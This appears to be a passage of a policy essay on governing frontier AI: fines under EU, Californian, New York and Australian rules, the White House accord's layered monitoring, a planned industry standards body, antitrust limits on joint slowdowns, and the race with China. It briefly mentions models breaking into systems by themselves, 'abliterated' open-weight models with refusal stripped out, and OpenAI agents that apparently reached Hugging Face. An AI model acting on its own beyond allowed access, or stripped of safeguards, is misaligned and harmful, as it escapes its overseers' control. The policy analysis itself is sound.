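A minimum standard settles in advance what counts as enough. A regulator can also step in before anyone suffers harm, so it doesn't have to prove what caused an attack or hope that the company can pay. It does have to notice skipped checks and punish them heavily enough that skipping no longer pays. The laws and plans differ greatly in how heavily they punish:

| Where | What the largest developers must do | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
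|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Test their models, protect them from attack and report serious incidents | The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| California | Publish a safety framework and keep to it, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
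| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Australia | Allow independent tests, keep their systems secure and report incidents quickly | Announced on 10 November, with no draft law yet | Not yet decided |

A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a developer that gains $50 million by releasing a model a month early, even if the state caught every violation. The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion, and the full fine would deter the same early release even if the Commission caught only one violation in ten. The Commission can also make a developer withdraw a model.

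California's law mainly requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The state can now enforce commitments that used to be voluntary, but this also gives developers a new reason to commit to less. Illinois legislators took up the subject in their own bill, SB 315.

Australia's rules would cover every frontier developer that wants to operate there, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet defined which companies or models count as frontier. A developer might keep its newest models out of a small market with strict rules. It would lose far more by leaving the EU, which has 450 million people, though Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions complaints that the AI Act already delays new models there. Britain hopes to form a group of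 willing countries through the G20, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to outline his ideas later in December.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. This support is some evidence that OpenAI would accept monitoring if its rivals were monitored too. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept delays, because an evaluator who finds a problem can't necessarily stop a release.

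Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She listed agreed ways to measure risk, channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without that duty, a developer under pressure could pass the testers' warnings to a committee and still release the model on schedule.

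### Promises without a penalty

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, so that they don't help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into systems by themselves.
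2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent directors reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts finds no formal way to enforce it. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a standard to audit against. If each company writes its own "internal" standard, a company could also pass its audit by setting a low one.

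Such a promise could be enough in a stag hunt, but only if each developer could see the others keeping it. Each company's audit reports go to a committee of its own board, so rivals would learn little from them unless the company published them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body of their own. Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The Information reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). According to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority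 for Frontier AI*), they had first wanted the government involved, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The planned body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could make auditors more careful if the body decertified lenient ones. It would help more if the body also chose the auditor, rather than leaving that choice to the developer.

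The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests, though. American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. An AI developer could refuse to join the new body, or leave if it disliked a ruling. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be covered at first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face rivals that did not have to follow its rules.

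The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration, has the same problem. Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it in November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

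### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement that directly set how fast each developer could go might do more, but it would probably break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, without weighing their effects. They judge others by a "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harm. A court might well treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court saw it as only that, even a very good safety reason would be unlikely to save the agreement.

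The Supreme Court has rejected an argument much like the one about the Moloch trap. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may stop courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

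Developers can lawfully do a good deal short of agreeing to slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which federal agencies accepted that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Sharing a model's vulnerabilities or incident reports looks similar. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier. Any company can slow down or bring in evaluators without an agreement with a rival. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a plan to fund safety research jointly while each developer sets its own timetable.

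AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, called the request "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any developer that had concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow.

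Such guidance would give developers limited assurance. In July, the Justice Department reopened a programme that tells companies in advance whether the department intends to challenge their plans. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued under the programme in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). Guidance also doesn't stop private lawsuits. In September, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this harmed people who pay for their models (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

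Competition law can protect safety as well as obstruct it. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls a case in which carmakers colluded over emissions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers setting a common safety standard could likewise agree to do no more than the minimum. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

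A law that made every developer wait would avoid the legal problem, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal among themselves. Amodei's essay on pacing also mentions government mediation as an alternative to an exemption. Either way, developers that want to slow down together need officials to take part, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in a joint slowdown.

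### Rules that protect the leaders

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let AI companies "form a safety cartel", though he thinks many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety. Rules could keep out the cheaper rivals that threaten OpenAI and Anthropic. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers began asking for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices, but she also believes some of their concern about safety is real.

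Even a well-meant rule can favour large companies. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on the audit, while one with $500 million spends 4%. The smaller company might have to give up building frontier models, and customers would have less choice.

Legislators can reduce the burden on small developers. California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so a threshold based on what a model can do would be safer, though harder to measure. Governments could also pay to test small developers' models. Von Thun wants competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, and he prefers the EU's approach over industry-written standards.

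The objection is stronger against an antitrust exemption or a standards body run by three leaders than against a law. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel, but he agreed that "AI needs guardrails" (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*), and his company signed the Paris call. Also, not all large companies want more rules. 李 reports that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the government's plan for a regulator, which suggests that they didn't expect to profit from it.

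### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against letting China catch up in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to stay ahead. If he is right, a rule that slows only American developers could let China gain that advantage.

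He also wanted American developers to guard their secrets and model weights far better. He thought a lead of a year or two would let the United States use some of that time to make AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve its security, so a delay can sometimes protect a lead as well as use it up.

The longer a rule makes American developers wait, the more of their lead over China it could use up. Amodei would accept a law requiring 90-day waits. Two of them would use up a six-month lead, the low end of his estimate, if American developers made no progress while they waited and China never slowed down. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, because American developers could do other work during the waits, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from. Amodei also supports tighter limits on China's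 access to advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead.

China has its own reasons to be careful. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for incidents, Axios reported. Such talks can help in a stag hunt, but they don't limit what either side builds.

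A real limit would require each country to check what the other was doing. Hidden progress undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a government has more ways to hide its progress than a firm does. Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. Those tests would not cover models that a developer kept to itself. Holland & Knight considers global coordination the most distant and speculative part of Amodei's plan.

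Based on these figures, fear of China is a weak reason to reject a delay of a few months, but a much better reason to reject a slowdown of a year or two that China hasn't joined.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

Rules can hold back one developer's model, but other developers may soon match its capabilities. A September report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Amodei's estimate for Chinese models is longer, and a gap on general tests may not match the gap in a specific ability such as planning cyberattacks. But if Mozilla is roughly right, safeguards that the law requires of OpenAI will keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about four months, unless the developers of open-weight models also add lasting safeguards.

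Lasting safeguards are hard to build into a model that anyone can modify. People already distribute "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, stripped of the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this doesn't make the models more capable.

A waiting period could use up time that defenders need. Suppose the law made developers hold back each finished model for 90 days, and open-weight developers kept working at the same speed. Software makers would then have about one month with the protected model, instead of four, before an unprotected one matched it. They would keep all four months if they could use the model during the wait to repair their software. OpenAI already limits the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a few testers, so a law could combine a public delay with early access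 for defenders.

The EU and Australia can apply their rules to foreign developers that want to do business there. They can fine these companies or keep them out of the market, but they can't stop a criminal from downloading a company's model elsewhere, and a country's courts have little power over a developer with no property there. A government has much more control over what developers do inside their own buildings. It could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents before they reached Hugging Face, and that rule would have worked just as well even if an equally capable open-weight model had already been in circulation.
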